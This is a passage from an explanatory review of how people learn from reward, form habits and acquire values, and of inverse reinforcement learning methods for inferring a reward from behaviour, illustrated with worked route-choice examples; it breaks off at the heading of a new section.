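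This person too prefers £50 today to £100 in two days, and £100 in twelve days to £50 in ten. But if both payments are still on offer after ten days, they learn that the risk was probably low. The chance that the £100 will still be available in two more days is now 11/13, so it is worth about £85 and they stick to their plan. A researcher could tell which kind of person they had been questioning only by asking again after ten days.

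### Learning from reward

A person could have inconsistent preferences between gambles and still learn about rewards as a reinforcement learning algorithm does. Psychologists usually model such learning with a rule that updates an estimate of each option's value after every outcome:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward − old estimate).

The term in brackets is the reward prediction error, and α is the learning rate. If you expect 50 points, receive 70 and have a learning rate of 0.2, your estimate rises to 54. The method is called model-free because the learner keeps only these running estimates and has no model of what each action leads to. A model-based learner works out the likely consequences of an action before choosing it.

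Model-free learning describes the behaviour of people and animals well. But in a simple task, many other processes would lead to nearly the same choices. For example, someone who remembers what happened last time looks like someone with a high learning rate. In *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, Collins (2025) reanalysed seven datasets, with 594 people in total, from an experiment designed to tell such processes apart.

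The participants saw pictures one at a time and had to learn which of three keys was correct for each. In six of the datasets, the computer always told them truthfully whether they were right. The number of pictures they had to learn at the same time varied from two to six. This matters because working memory can hold only a few things for a short time, whereas the standard learning rule updates each estimate separately and has no such limit. People learned almost immediately with two pictures but improved gradually with six, and researchers had long attributed the gradual improvement to reinforcement learning.

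Collins looked closely at people's mistakes. Each picture had two wrong keys. Suppose you have wrongly pressed the left key three times for the elephant and the right key once. A learner who takes negative feedback into account should avoid the left key more than the right one, so any further mistake should usually be the one they have made less often.

People followed this pattern when they had few pictures to learn. With six pictures, it vanished in four of the five datasets that tested that many. In two datasets, the pattern reversed late in learning when there were many pictures, and people tended to repeat the error they had already made more often. Random carelessness does not explain the pattern's disappearance, because enough carelessness to hide it would also have made people much worse at the task.

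No mixture of working memory and standard reinforcement learning that Collins tried could reproduce these errors. Even a version in which the slow process ignored negative feedback failed, because working memory still helped people avoid repeating some errors. To match the data, the slow process had to make repeating an error more likely. In the best-fitting model, it strengthens the link between a picture and a key whenever the person presses that key for that picture, whether or not the answer is correct. If a link has a strength of 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.2, pressing a wrong key lowers the strength to 0.4 under the standard rule but raises it to 0.6 under this one.

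On its own, such a habit learns nothing useful. In Collins's simulations of a choice between two options, it performed at chance however good the better option was. But memory steers some of the early choices towards the correct option, and the habit strengthens whatever the person does most, so it soon favours the correct option too and behaves much like a reinforcement learner. Most experiments offer only two options, which makes the test on repeated errors impossible because there is only one possible error.

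The same model also fitted best in the seventh dataset, where 34 people sometimes received misleading feedback. Collins does not rule out reinforcement learning. A model that combined it with memory and habit fitted worse than the one with only memory and habit, but it could reproduce the pattern of errors, and reinforcement learning may play a larger part in other tasks.

### Habits without values

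*Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* (2026) reports evidence that people acquire habitual action sequences through repetition alone, and that the habit is stronger the more often they have repeated the sequence. *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task* (2025) also describes a tendency to repeat action sequences that does not depend directly on past rewards.

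*Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* points out that model-free learning depends entirely on how rewarding past outcomes were, as when a dog learns to obey because it gets a treat, whereas a habit can carry on regardless of its outcome. This distinction conflicts with the common practice of treating habits as model-free learning.

Habits of this kind are a problem for IRL. Suppose the driver first took the bridge because her usual road was closed, and has kept taking it because she took it the day before. Most of her trips then reflect only her earlier trips, but a model that assumes Boltzmann rationality would count each one as further evidence that she values the bridge.

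### What the best classical model misses

Collins compared models that a researcher had thought of in advance. Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues used neural networks to estimate how much such models leave out (*Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, 2026). In their experiment, 862 people made 617,871 valid choices between four keys, each paying between 1 and 100 points. The payments drifted over time, so the best key kept changing.

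The researchers compared 48 variants of the standard learning rule. The best had six adjustable parameters, including one for forgetting and one for a tendency to repeat the last action. It correctly predicted 60.6% of the choices of people whose data were not used to fit it, compared with 25% for guessing. A recurrent neural network, which can carry forward any useful information from earlier trials, predicted 68.3%.

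To locate the gap, Eckstein and colleagues replaced parts of the classical model with small neural networks:

| Model | Choices predicted |
|---|---|
| Best classical model | 60.6% |
| Same structure, with any update rule | 60.8% |
| Updates that also depend on the other options | 65.4% |
| Updates that also depend on a rich memory of the past | 68.3% |
| Unrestricted recurrent network | 68.3% |

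Letting the model learn any update rule barely helped, and the rule it learned was close to the standard one, so the classical formula was about as good as any of its kind. The model fell short because it assumed that people carry only one running estimate per option and a record of their last action from one trial to the next. A model with a richer memory did as well as the unrestricted network, even though it still processed rewards and actions separately.

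Suppose one person gets 40 points from a key and then 60, while another gets 80 and then 60. The classical model predicts that the second person is more likely to press the key again, because their running average is higher. In the experiment, however, people were more likely to stay with a key whose payments had just risen. They also often pressed one key many times in a row and then tried all four in turn, and the classical model did not reproduce these runs and cycles well.

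Some of the network's advantage could come from picking up differences between participants rather than describing how each of them learns. The researchers' additional analyses suggest this does not explain their main results. The network also failed to predict about a third of choices, and nobody knows how much of that is due to chance.

Participants were still good at collecting points, averaging about 67 on a scale where random choice scores 0 and always picking the best key scores 100. The results are therefore evidence against a theory of how people learn to get rewards, but they don't show whether people were trying to maximise their points.

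### Programs written by AI

A network that predicts choices well does not give psychologists an explanation they can use. *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* (Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues, 2026) used a large language model to write theories of the same human data as short computer programs. The system repeatedly edited the programs and kept those that predicted choices best. It then simplified them while keeping their accuracy above a set floor. The researchers applied the same method to data from monkeys, rats and fruit flies.

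The programs for the human data suggested that when a person receives a reward from a key, that reward completely replaces the key's old value, while the values of the other three keys drift towards a recent average of all rewards. A large reward on the last press therefore encourages a person to stay, but a large reward a few presses earlier encourages them to switch, because it has raised the values of the other keys and no longer counts towards the value of the key itself. Kasenberg and colleagues found this pattern when they went back to the data. It also fits the preference for rising payments, since a low earlier payment raises the other keys' values less.

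Two of the programs also had a surprising feature in which the tendency to repeat an action could disappear completely after a single different action. Standard models predict that the longer people have been pressing a key, the more likely they are to return to it after switching away. These programs predicted that, beyond a certain length, a longer run makes return less likely, and the data also supported this prediction.

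Kasenberg and colleagues and Collins both conclude that memory of recent outcomes, together with a tendency to repeat actions, explains much of the behaviour usually attributed to gradual value learning. In Collins's account, the tendency to repeat actions builds up slowly and lasts, whereas in Kasenberg and colleagues' account it can vanish in a single trial. This may be because the correct key never changed within a block of Collins's experiment, while the best key kept changing in Kasenberg and colleagues' task.

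The monkey data are relevant to whether a single number can represent everything an animal seeks. Earlier models added a bonus for novelty to an option's expected reward, and this bonus faded as the monkey learned. These models underestimated how strongly monkeys first sought out new pictures. Eight of the nine programs for these data instead tracked novelty and reward separately and combined them only when choosing.

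Kasenberg and colleagues describe all these programs as candidate hypotheses. A program can predict choices well without resembling what the brain does, so a stronger test would be to look for its variables in brain recordings.

### The case for model-free learning

Some of the best evidence that people learn model-free values comes from the two-step task. In a typical version, a player chooses left or right. Left leads to a green screen 80% of the time and a yellow one otherwise, and the odds are reversed for right. The player then makes another choice, which may earn a reward.

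Suppose you choose left, happen to land on yellow, which is unlikely from there, and win. A player who understands the game should now choose right, which leads to yellow more often. A model-free learner will choose left again, because left came before a reward. People show a mixture of both tendencies.

Dezfouli and Balleine argued that this mixture could arise without model-free learning. A person might plan a whole sequence, such as "left, then left", carry it out without paying attention to the screen in between, and then credit the sequence with the win. Morris and Cushman (2019), in *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?*, showed in simulations that this explanation works only if all wins look alike. They therefore changed the rewards from win or nothing to a range from −5 to 5 points, and made the reward screen show clearly which path had led to the outcome. In the first of their two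 experiments, 96 people still tended to repeat a first choice after it was followed by a reward, even when they had reached that reward by the unlikely route. They also used planned sequences.

A habit that doesn't depend on outcomes can't explain this result, because people's tendency to repeat a choice depended on the reward. But remembering that "left was rewarded last time" could produce it, and working memory in Collins's account does respond to outcomes. To distinguish this kind of memory from a running estimate, an experiment would have to vary how much people must remember, as Collins's did. For now, the two-step results are good evidence that people reuse rewarded actions without working out why they were rewarded, and weaker evidence that they do so by updating a running estimate.

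### Dopamine

Much of the support for model-free learning comes from neuroscience. Morris and Cushman cite recordings from primates in which brief bursts of activity in midbrain dopamine neurons track the reward prediction error. Brain scans show related signals in the human striatum, which receives much of the midbrain's dopamine. Collins notes that disrupting the circuits between the cortex and the striatum impairs learning in the ways the theory predicts.

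Eckstein and colleagues, however, point to more recent studies in which signals that researchers had identified with learned values were far more varied than the standard models allow. Collins cites recent evidence that dopamine activity in the striatum is also varied, and that some of it looks like the process in her model that ignores outcomes.

Several explanations could reconcile a prediction error in the brain with behaviour that seems not to use one. The striatum may learn values that have little influence on choices in these tasks. Or it may support a more deliberate kind of learning than researchers assumed, while habits form in the cortex. Dopamine also supports working memory, so the signal could be part of the memory process. Collins considers this last explanation unlikely, because people's choices do reflect gradual learning when they are tested much later, after working memory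 has faded.

A prediction error in the brain would show that the brain compares an outcome with an expectation, but it would not reveal the person's reward function. To learn what the person values, a researcher would still have to find out which outcomes raise the signal, on what scale, and how the other available outcomes affect it.

### Apparent errors as a good use of limited computation

Much of the behaviour in these experiments looks less foolish once we account for the time and effort that thinking takes. Lichtenstein and Slovic suggested in 1971 that a crude way of pricing bets might save effort and usually lead to nearly the same result as a perfect one. It fails badly only if somebody deliberately exploits it, as with a money pump, and few people ever face that. The idea that people do as well as they can with limited time, memory and attention is now called resource rationality.

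Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle*, turn the idea into a single formula. Their artificial agent has a simple default policy and a more elaborate control policy that can override it. The agent maximises

expected reward − λ × (complexity of the default policy + cost of departing from it),

where λ sets how much simplicity matters. Both costs are amounts of information, so the default policy works like a compressed summary of what the agent usually ends up doing.

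In one simulation, the agent learned to reach either of two places when told to, though one was its goal more often. When the researchers removed the control policy, the agent always went to the more common goal. Similarly, people with damage to part of the prefrontal cortex often head for a familiar place when asked to go somewhere new. The complete agent also learned new tasks faster than one without the simplicity terms, so habits were an advantage. Moskovitz and colleagues show that habits could arise from a sensible compromise. They reproduced broad patterns from earlier experiments but did not fit individual people's choices, so it remains open how closely human habits follow the formula.

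Range adaptation fits this account too. Neurons have a maximum firing rate, so a brain that represented ten cents and ten thousand euros on one fixed scale could barely distinguish ten cents from twenty. Even Collins's outcome-blind habit may be worthwhile, because it uses a simpler rule than reinforcement learning and reaches nearly the same policy.

If we can choose the penalty for thinking after seeing the behaviour, then every choice is optimal for some combination of reward and penalty, just as every policy is optimal for some reward. The theory is testable only when we set the penalty from independent evidence, such as a measured limit on memory, and use it to predict which errors will increase with load. Collins provides such a test by varying the set size. Researchers inferring rewards from the behaviour of people with such limits must estimate the reward and the limits together,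 as discussed in a later section.

### What points cannot show

Most of the experiments on learning used points or small sums of money that the experimenter assigned to keys and symbols. Eckstein and colleagues paid their participants £12 an hour whatever they scored. Someone who cycled through all four keys may have been exploring to score more later, but they may also have been curious or bored, and would have lost no pay by it. The Allais experiments suggest that real stakes affect choices, because the usual pattern is more common when the prizes are imaginary.

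These experiments also run on a much shorter time scale than ordinary life. A block in Eckstein's experiment consisted of 150 choices, each taking a few seconds and producing an immediate score. A person choosing a career gets few attempts and may wait years for a result, which nobody scores. Working memory probably contributes much less to such a decision than to pressing the right key when an elephant appears on a screen. Habits formed over decades may be much stronger than any formed in an hour. The value of many real rewards also changes with the state of the body, which is central to homeostatic accounts of reward. Points in an experiment are worth the same whether or not the person is hungry.

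The experimenter in these tasks decides what counts as a reward, so Bavard and colleagues can call it irrational to prefer 7.5 cents to 25 cents, and Collins can count a repeated key press as an error. Nobody has defined the reward for a driver who takes the slower road home, so an observer cannot use the same methods to tell whether she made a mistake or likes the view.

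## Where human goals come from and how complex they are

Outside the laboratory, people and other animals have to work out for themselves how rewarding an experience is. They receive only sensations, such as the taste of an apple or the warmth of an embrace. Reinforcement learning theory, however, assumes that the environment sends the agent a reward directly, as a video game sends a program its score. Juechems and Summerfield (2019), in *Where does value come from?*, call this mismatch the reward paradox.

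Any rule that turns sensations into reward has to take the person's state into account. A hamburger, for example, is worth less to someone who is nervous about an exam or has become a vegetarian. Juechems and Summerfield agree that the brain has dedicated mechanisms for needs like hunger and fatigue, but if evolution had simply fixed a reward for each sensation, that would not explain these differences.

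### Reward as progress towards a set point

The body keeps variables such as temperature and blood glucose within narrow bounds, which physiologists call homeostasis. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, use this to define reward. Each variable has a set point, its ideal level. The drive D is the distance between the body's present state and the set points, and an outcome's reward is the amount by which it shortens that distance:

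reward = D(before) − D(after)

Suppose an animal is 3 units short of food and 4 units short of water. If we use straight-line distance, its drive is √(3² + 4²) = 5. Drinking one unit of water reduces the drive to about 4.24, a reward of 0.76. Eating one unit of food reduces it only to 4.47, a reward of 0.53, so the animal should drink first. The next three units of water bring rewards of 0.64, 0.44 and 0.16. A fifth would take the animal past its set point, for a reward of −0.16. Meeting both needs in full brings a total reward of 5, although meeting only the need for water brings 2 and meeting only the need for food brings 1.

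If water is the only need, the reward in this example is the amount the animal drinks. Juechems and Summerfield point out that the standard theory therefore works well for thirsty monkeys in a laboratory, where researchers usually end the session once the monkey is no longer thirsty enough to work.

Keramati and Gutkin prove that an animal that maximises its discounted reward also minimises its discounted distance from the set point. If D₀ is the drive at the start and D₁, D₂ and so on are the drives after each step, the discounted rewards add up to

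(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + … = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The animal cannot change D₀, so it can increase the total only by keeping the later drives small. Without discounting, the intermediate terms cancel and the total depends only on the first and last states. An animal that nearly starves before it eats then gets the same total as one that eats on time. Keramati and Gutkin conclude that animals have to discount future rewards to stay healthy.

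Older theories of this kind lost support because animals keep eating after researchers put food directly into their stomachs, and drink saccharin, which has no nutritional value. Keramati and Gutkin reply that the brain uses taste to estimate what an outcome will do for the body, and that this estimate can be wrong. This plausibly explains why animals drink saccharin, but Juechems and Summerfield concede that people do some things purely because they like them, such as taking another bite of dessert when full.

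Animals also have to learn when an outcome is worth having. *On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2026) describes a 1992 experiment in which Balleine trained hungry rats to press a lever for food and later let some of them eat their fill. While the lever delivered nothing, the full rats pressed it as often as the hungry ones, because they had only ever eaten this food when hungry. When the lever delivered food again, the full rats stopped pressing after a few trials. Someone who saw only the first test would have concluded that hunger doesn't affect how much a rat values food.

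Juechems and Summerfield suggest that people also learn set points for money, health, status and moral worth. A student choosing a career might decide to become a lawyer and then do whatever brings her closer to that, without comparing every possible future. Similarly, some taxi drivers go home once they have earned a fixed amount, even on days when customers are plentiful. But the theory does not specify which set points a person will learn, so a researcher could fit any behaviour by adding more of them.

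On the homeostatic account, the reward function could be short, with a few set points and a formula for the body's distance from them. But anyone using inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to infer it would still have to observe the state of the person's body.

### Motives without a bodily need

Kittens chase string and commuters do crosswords for no further benefit, which psychologists call intrinsic motivation. Rigoli finds good evidence for two kinds of innate motive beyond physical needs. In every culture studied, very young children spontaneously help others and seek closeness with adults. They also pursue novelty and surprise when no other reward is available. AI researchers have built similar motives into artificial agents, often as a bonus for exploring, and these agents tend to learn faster. Juechems and Summerfield note that these bonuses usually supplement a reward supplied by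 a designer, so they only partly explain where reward comes from.

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, argues that an animal may need several rewards at once. His essay *Reward Is Not Enough*, which shares its title with Glukhov's, uses the example of a young bird learning to sing. While the bird is singing, a better song should bring more reward. But when it chooses between practising and looking for food, practice should be more rewarding the worse it sings. Rewarding improvement doesn't solve the problem, because a bird that improves slowly would give up. According to Byrnes, the bird's brain sends one reward signal to the area that controls the song and a different one to the area that decides how the bird spends its time. If human brains do the same, no single reward function describes everything their learning processes optimise.

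### Goals that people invent

Gareth Wild set out to park in every space in a supermarket car park. People have no innate drive to do this, yet they invent such goals all the time. In *Goals as reward-producing programs*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2025) collected 98 of these goals by asking people to make up a scored single-player game in a simulation of a child's bedroom full of toys.

The researchers translated each game by hand into a small programming language. Every program specifies what the player has to do and how it earns points, and some also specify how to arrange the room and when the game ends. The language has terms for relations, such as "in" and "on", and for order in time, such as "then" and "until". A computer can run the program on a record of someone's play to score it. In one game, the player gets a point for throwing a ball against a wall and catching it. A Markov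 reward could express this only if the state included the throw and the bounce.

The games had a lot in common. Davidson and colleagues counted 126 different structures in the programs, and the five most common accounted for 47.5% of all occurrences. But half of the structures appeared only once.

They then built a system that invents games. It scored each program on how human-like it was, using 89 features such as the program's length and whether any of its conditions were redundant. To weight these features, the researchers damaged copies of the human games at random and adjusted the weights until the originals scored higher. The system then ran an evolutionary search. It sorted programs into cells by the kind of game they described, altered one at random, and kept the result if its cell was empty or if it scored higher than the program already there.

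One hundred people rated a mix of human and generated games without knowing which were which. When generated games came from cells that also contained a human game, their ratings did not differ significantly from those of human games on any of seven qualities, including fun and human-likeness. The raters often disagreed, so this is only moderate evidence that the two kinds of game are equally good. They rated generated games from the other cells as less human-like and less fun. In one of those games, players throw golf balls into a bin and then lose points for every ball that stays there. The highest-scoring games also seemed less creative.

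Ninety-eight examples were enough for Davidson and colleagues' system to generate plausible new goals, which suggests that invented goals share a compact structure. But the researchers chose the language for writing goals as programs to fit the games they had collected, so the system started with much of that structure. They also acknowledge that it is not obvious how to write a goal like "I want to do well in school" as a program.

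### The case that values are irreducibly many

The philosopher William Frankena listed things that many people and cultures seem to value for their own sake, including life, health, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, love, freedom, fairness, achievement, adventure and a good reputation. Arbital's *Complexity of value* (2016), an encyclopedia entry that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky edited with others, argues that no short program could capture everything on such a list. The entry uses Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces something. A million zeros are simple by this measure because a short program can print them, but a sequence of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no such short program.

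People seem to care about more than happiness, so we probably can't shorten the list by treating every other item as a means to it. Freedom, for example, tends to make people happier, but Arbital argues that a powerful agent that cared only about happiness would have no use for freedom and would create a large number of brains fixed at maximum happiness. Most people are appalled by this outcome, which is good evidence that happiness is not all they care about.

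The entry's other argument is based on counting. There are far fewer short strings than long ones, so fewer than 1 in 1,024 strings of 1,000 bytes have a description of 990 bytes. By analogy, the entry concludes, we should expect attempts to reduce human values to a simple principle to fail. This argument is much weaker, because it is about strings picked at random. The digits of π look random, but a short program can print them. Human values came from evolution and learning, and counting strings does not show whether those processes produced something with a short description.

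Yudkowsky himself thinks that the many things humans value have a single, simple source. In *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), he points out that natural selection favours only traits that leave more copies of an animal's genes, but no early brain could foresee that eating fat in the autumn would lead to offspring the following summer. Page (2026), in *What AI progress teaches us about human psychology*, adds that calculating how every action affects reproduction would be too demanding for any animal. Instead, animals evolved to find particular things rewarding, such as sugar, sex and strong alliances. Humans still enjoy these things even when they don't help reproduction, as when people have sex using contraception.

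A simple source can therefore have a complicated result. Kolmogorov complexity does not capture this difference, because it measures only a program's length, not its running time. An Arbital entry describes a short program that finds human values by simulating evolution repeatedly until a species like ours appears. Such a program would make human values technically simple, but it would need an unrealistic amount of computing power and would create and discard a hundred billion intelligent species. The entry therefore limits its claim to descriptions that are usable in practice.

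### A few dozen drives and a lifetime of learning

Byrnes thinks the brain contains a fairly compact source of human values. *Two subsystems* (Byrnes, 2026) divides the brain into two parts. More than 90% of it, including the cortex, starts with no knowledge and learns from experience. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, comes largely from the genes and sends reward signals to the learning part. Byrnes's *Social drives 1* describes a reward function that makes pain bad and eating when hungry good, and includes "dozens of other things".

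Nobody is born wanting to get out of debt. Genes can't attach a reward to the idea of debt because they can't specify in advance which neurons will represent it. Byrnes thinks such goals come from innate drives combined with what a person has learned, and in *New version of Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* he extends this explanation to compassion and justice. How this works for social motives is still unclear, and Byrnes describes his preprint *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026) as a sketch. The 90% figure is an estimate of how much of the brain learns from scratch, not of how much of human motivation is innate.

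Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022, starts from a similar idea. When a toddler tastes juice, the brain strengthens whatever thoughts and movements led to the taste, so the toddler becomes more likely to reach for juice next time. Over the years, such events leave a person with many separate influences on behaviour, which Pope and Turner call shards. Each is active mainly in situations like the ones that formed it. In "Reward is not the optimization target", Turner argues more generally that reward shapes what a learner wants but does not necessarily become what it wants. For example, most people avoid heroin even though they know it would feel extremely good.

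If shard theory is right, someone could know the brain's exact reward function and still not know what a person values. Two children with the same drives could grow up to want different things because they found different things rewarding early on. Dozens of drives and a lifetime of learning could easily produce values with no short description, so Byrnes and shard theorists don't contradict Yudkowsky.

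### Predicting one value from another

De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, does contradict him, and calls the claim that human values are irreducibly complex false. The paper starts from what it calls the value generalisation problem, which is that people care about far more things than their behaviour can reveal. Most of us would hate to find a scorpion in the bedroom, but few of us have had the chance to show it. Yet we can confidently predict that a stranger would hate it, because we assume that the stranger wants to stay healthy and knows that scorpions sting.

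De Font-Reaulx writes the value of an outcome o as

V(o) = r(o) + the sum of o's impacts on other outcomes,

where r(o) is the value that o has in itself. The impact on another outcome is the difference that o makes to its expected value, given what the person believes. Suppose Miriam gives having flu a value of −100 and avoiding it a value of 0. She thinks that a vaccination would cut her risk of flu from 15% to 5%. Its impact is then −5 − (−15) = 10. If a sore arm costs her 2, being vaccinated is worth 8 to her. If she learned that she was already immune, it would be worth −2.

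An IRL algorithm that observes Miriam getting vaccinated may infer that she finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself. It would then predict that she would still want the vaccine after learning she was immune, and it could not infer that she wants to avoid flu. De Font-Reaulx attributes this to the use of utility functions, which can record how much someone values an outcome but not why.

The argument shows that many values depend on others, but not that there are only a few basic ones. The formula allows every outcome to have its own r(o), and de Font-Reaulx does not say how many do. Scorpions are also an easy case, because almost everyone wants to avoid pain and agrees about what scorpions do. It is much harder to predict whether a stranger would want to know about a partner's old affair, even if we know the stranger values both honesty and peace of mind.

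Rigoli describes an experiment that tests whether rats can come to value a means to a reward for its own sake. Parkinson and colleagues (2005) repeatedly presented a neutral cue followed by sugar water, and then made the rats associate the sugar water with sickness. Next, they gave the rats a lever that produced only the cue. If the rats valued the cue only as a sign of sugar water, they would have had no reason to press the lever, but they pressed it anyway. In de Font-Reaulx's terms, the cue had acquired an r(o) of its own.

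Rigoli suggests that this kind of learning evolved because it simplifies decisions, since an animal that values the cue itself doesn't have to think ahead to the food. He also argues that people acquire new ends by imitation, coming to want what they see others pursuing. If so, the number of basic values grows over a lifetime, and even a complete list of innate drives would not be enough to predict the values acquired later.

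### How much evidence inference would need

If values are many and independent, evidence about one doesn't help us infer another. Even so, the amount of data we need may not be enormous. A yes-or-no answer provides at most one bit of information, so identifying an arbitrary 1,000-byte description of someone's values would take at least 8,000 answers. The greater difficulty is that the data may never include the situations that matter. Arbital gives the example of an AI that has learned everything about a good life except that somebody has to be conscious to experience it. Everyone we observe takes this for granted, so hardly any of their choices depend on it.

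People also write about their values, including ones they never have occasion to act on. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) argues that GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released that year, could already tell good outcomes from bad ones nearly as well as an average person. Yudkowsky had illustrated the complexity of value with a genie that is asked to get your mother out of a burning building and might do so by throwing her out. GPT-4 generally understood what people meant by such requests. This is good evidence that a machine can learn ordinary human judgements from text, but not that those judgements are simple, because the model learned from far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Barnett does not claim that GPT-4 cared about the values it could describe.

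If values grow out of a few dozen drives, researchers could estimate the drives by pooling data from many people, since nearly everyone shares them. To predict what a particular adult wants, however, they would also need to know what that person had learned and in what order, or observe the person's values directly. Shard theory suggests that they would have to observe those values in many situations, because a value that governs someone's behaviour at work may have little influence at home.

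De Font-Reaulx's approach could need the least data about choices, but it requires knowing what people believe, such as how often the driver thinks the bridge jams. We would also have to check whether each means had become an end. The driver may have started taking the bridge to save time and since come to enjoy crossing the river. Her usual trips would look the same under either motive, so we would have to see what she does when the bridge is no longer faster.

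## Algorithms that infer a reward from behaviour

Most inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) algorithms take as input a Markov decision process (MDP) without its reward function, a set of demonstrations and a list of features. Features are measurable properties of a state or a path, such as the number of minutes a path takes. The algorithm returns a weight for each feature, and the inferred reward is the weighted sum of the features. The algorithms differ mainly in how they model the demonstrator's behaviour, and therefore in which weights best explain the demonstrations under each model.

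We can try most of them on one example. A man drives to work by any of three routes, and over many mornings he has divided his trips between them like this:

| Route | Minutes | Scenic | Share of trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 20 | no | 50% |
| River road | 25 | yes | 40% |
| Hill road | 30 | yes | 10% |

We want one weight for each minute of driving and one for scenery.

### Making the observed policy optimal

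The early method in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* assumes that the demonstrator acts optimally. In every state, the action the demonstrator takes must then be at least as good as each alternative:

Q(s, observed action) ≥ Q(s, other action).

Suppose the driver always takes the motorway. If each minute has a weight of −1, these inequalities imply that scenery is worth at most five minutes to him, since otherwise he would take the river road. Any lower value also fits his choice, and so does a reward of zero for everything.

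Ng and Russell choose the solution that separates the observed policy from the alternatives by the largest margin, which linear programming can find efficiently. But a large margin isn't evidence that the reward is the driver's own. If both weights must lie between −1 and 1, the margin is largest when each minute and scenery both have a weight of −1. We would conclude that the driver dislikes scenery, when we only know that he doesn't like it enough to spend five more minutes on it.

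His actual records are even harder to fit with this method. He takes all three routes, so all three would have to be equally good, which is only possible if both weights are zero.

### Matching the demonstrator's averages

*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) addresses the easier problem of finding a policy that does as well as the demonstrator's, whether or not it finds the right reward. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, a policy's expected return depends only on its feature expectations, the expected discounted total of each feature. Our driver averages 23 minutes a trip, and half his trips are scenic. Any policy with the same averages has the same expected return as his, whatever weights he gives to time and scenery.

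The algorithm has four steps:

1. Pick any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the largest margin.
3. Stop if that margin is small enough.
4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection and go back to step 2.

Suppose we measure time in units of ten minutes, so that the two features have similar sizes, and start with a policy of always taking the hill road. This policy has more driving and more scenery than the driver's averages, so the algorithm gives both features negative weights, which make the motorway the best route. The mixture of these two routes closest to the driver's averages is 60% motorway and 40% hill road, which takes 24 minutes on average and is scenic 40% of the time. This is slower and less scenic than the driver's averages,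 so the next weights penalise time and reward scenery, treating a scenic trip as worth ten extra minutes, and the river road becomes the best route. A mixture of all three routes, at 50%, 40% and 10%, then matches the driver's averages exactly, and the algorithm stops.

Under the last weights, scenery was worth ten minutes, more than twice the figure the next method gives for the same trips. Abbeel and Ng say that their guarantee covers performance and not the reward. In return, the number of demonstrations their method needs grows with the number of features rather than the number of states.

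Abbeel and Ng tested their algorithm in a highway simulator, where one of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles, including one that hit as many cars as possible. Each learned policy resembled the demonstrated style. But a person chose each policy by inspection after 30 rounds of the algorithm, so the success was not fully automatic.

### Maximum entropy

Usually, many distributions over paths match the same averages. For example, the driver would average 23 minutes if he took the motorway 70% of the time and the hill road otherwise, or the motorway 40% of the time and the river road otherwise. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) choose among these the distribution with the highest entropy, which is a measure of how evenly probability is spread. This distribution shows no preference between paths beyond what the averages require.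 For an average of 23 minutes, it gives about 55% to the motorway, 29% to the river road and 15% to the hill road.

When the outcomes of actions are certain, the answer always has the form

P(path) ∝ exp(w · f),

where f lists the path's total for each feature and w lists the weights. This is Boltzmann rationality with β = 1, applied to whole paths. The algorithm looks for the weights that make the observed trips most probable. To improve the weights, it follows the gradient, which for each feature is

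observed average − average expected under the current weights.

If we start our driver's weights at zero, the model gives each route a third of the trips, for an average of 25 minutes and a scenic share of 67%. The observed figures are 23 minutes and 50%, so the gradient is −2 for time and −0.17 for scenery. A step of a tenth of the gradient gives weights of −0.2 and −0.017. The model now assigns 67% of trips to the motorway, for an average of 22.1 minutes and a scenic share of 33%. Both figures are now below the observed ones, so the next step raises both weights. The weight for scenery ends up positive, but it falls at first because the scenic roads are also the slow ones.

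The gradient reaches zero when the expected averages match the observed ones. With only three routes, we can find that point directly. The river and hill roads are both scenic and differ by five minutes, and the driver takes the river road four times as often. So

−5 × w(time) = ln(0.4 / 0.1) = 1.386, which gives w(time) ≈ −0.277.

Compared with the motorway, the river road adds five minutes and scenery:

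5 × w(time) + w(scenery) = ln(0.4 / 0.5) = −0.223, which gives w(scenery) ≈ 1.163.

Scenery is therefore worth 1.163 / 0.277, or about 4.2 minutes. If we had assumed β = 2, both weights would be half as large, but scenery would still be worth 4.2 minutes. The perfect fit is not evidence that the driver weighs time against scenery, because two weights can reproduce any split between these three routes. To test the model, we would need to add a fourth route or change one of the three.

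A real road network has too many paths to list, so Ziebart and colleagues work backwards from the destination. At each junction, they add up the exponentiated rewards of all the ways to continue, which gives the probability of each turn. They then work forwards from the start to calculate how often the driver would use each road.

They applied this to 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, using a network of more than 300,000 road segments and 22 features, such as road type and the number of left turns. On 7,403 trips not used to fit the model, its most likely route covered an average of 79% of the distance the driver drove, while the fastest route covered 72%. The predicted route matched at least 90% of the real one on 53% of trips, compared with 43% for the fastest route. The learned preferences improved the predictions, but travel time alone explained most of what the taxi drivers did.

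The 2008 method handles chance only approximately and overestimates the appeal of gambles. For the woman choosing between the bridge and the ring road, Boltzmann rationality with β = 1 predicts that she takes the bridge on 73% of mornings. The 2008 formula predicts 85%, because it averages the exponentials of the returns, which gives the lucky trips too much weight. Rawat and Rust explain that Ziebart's later version, maximum causal entropy, removes this bias by counting only the randomness in people's choices, not the randomness in the traffic.

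### A distribution over rewards

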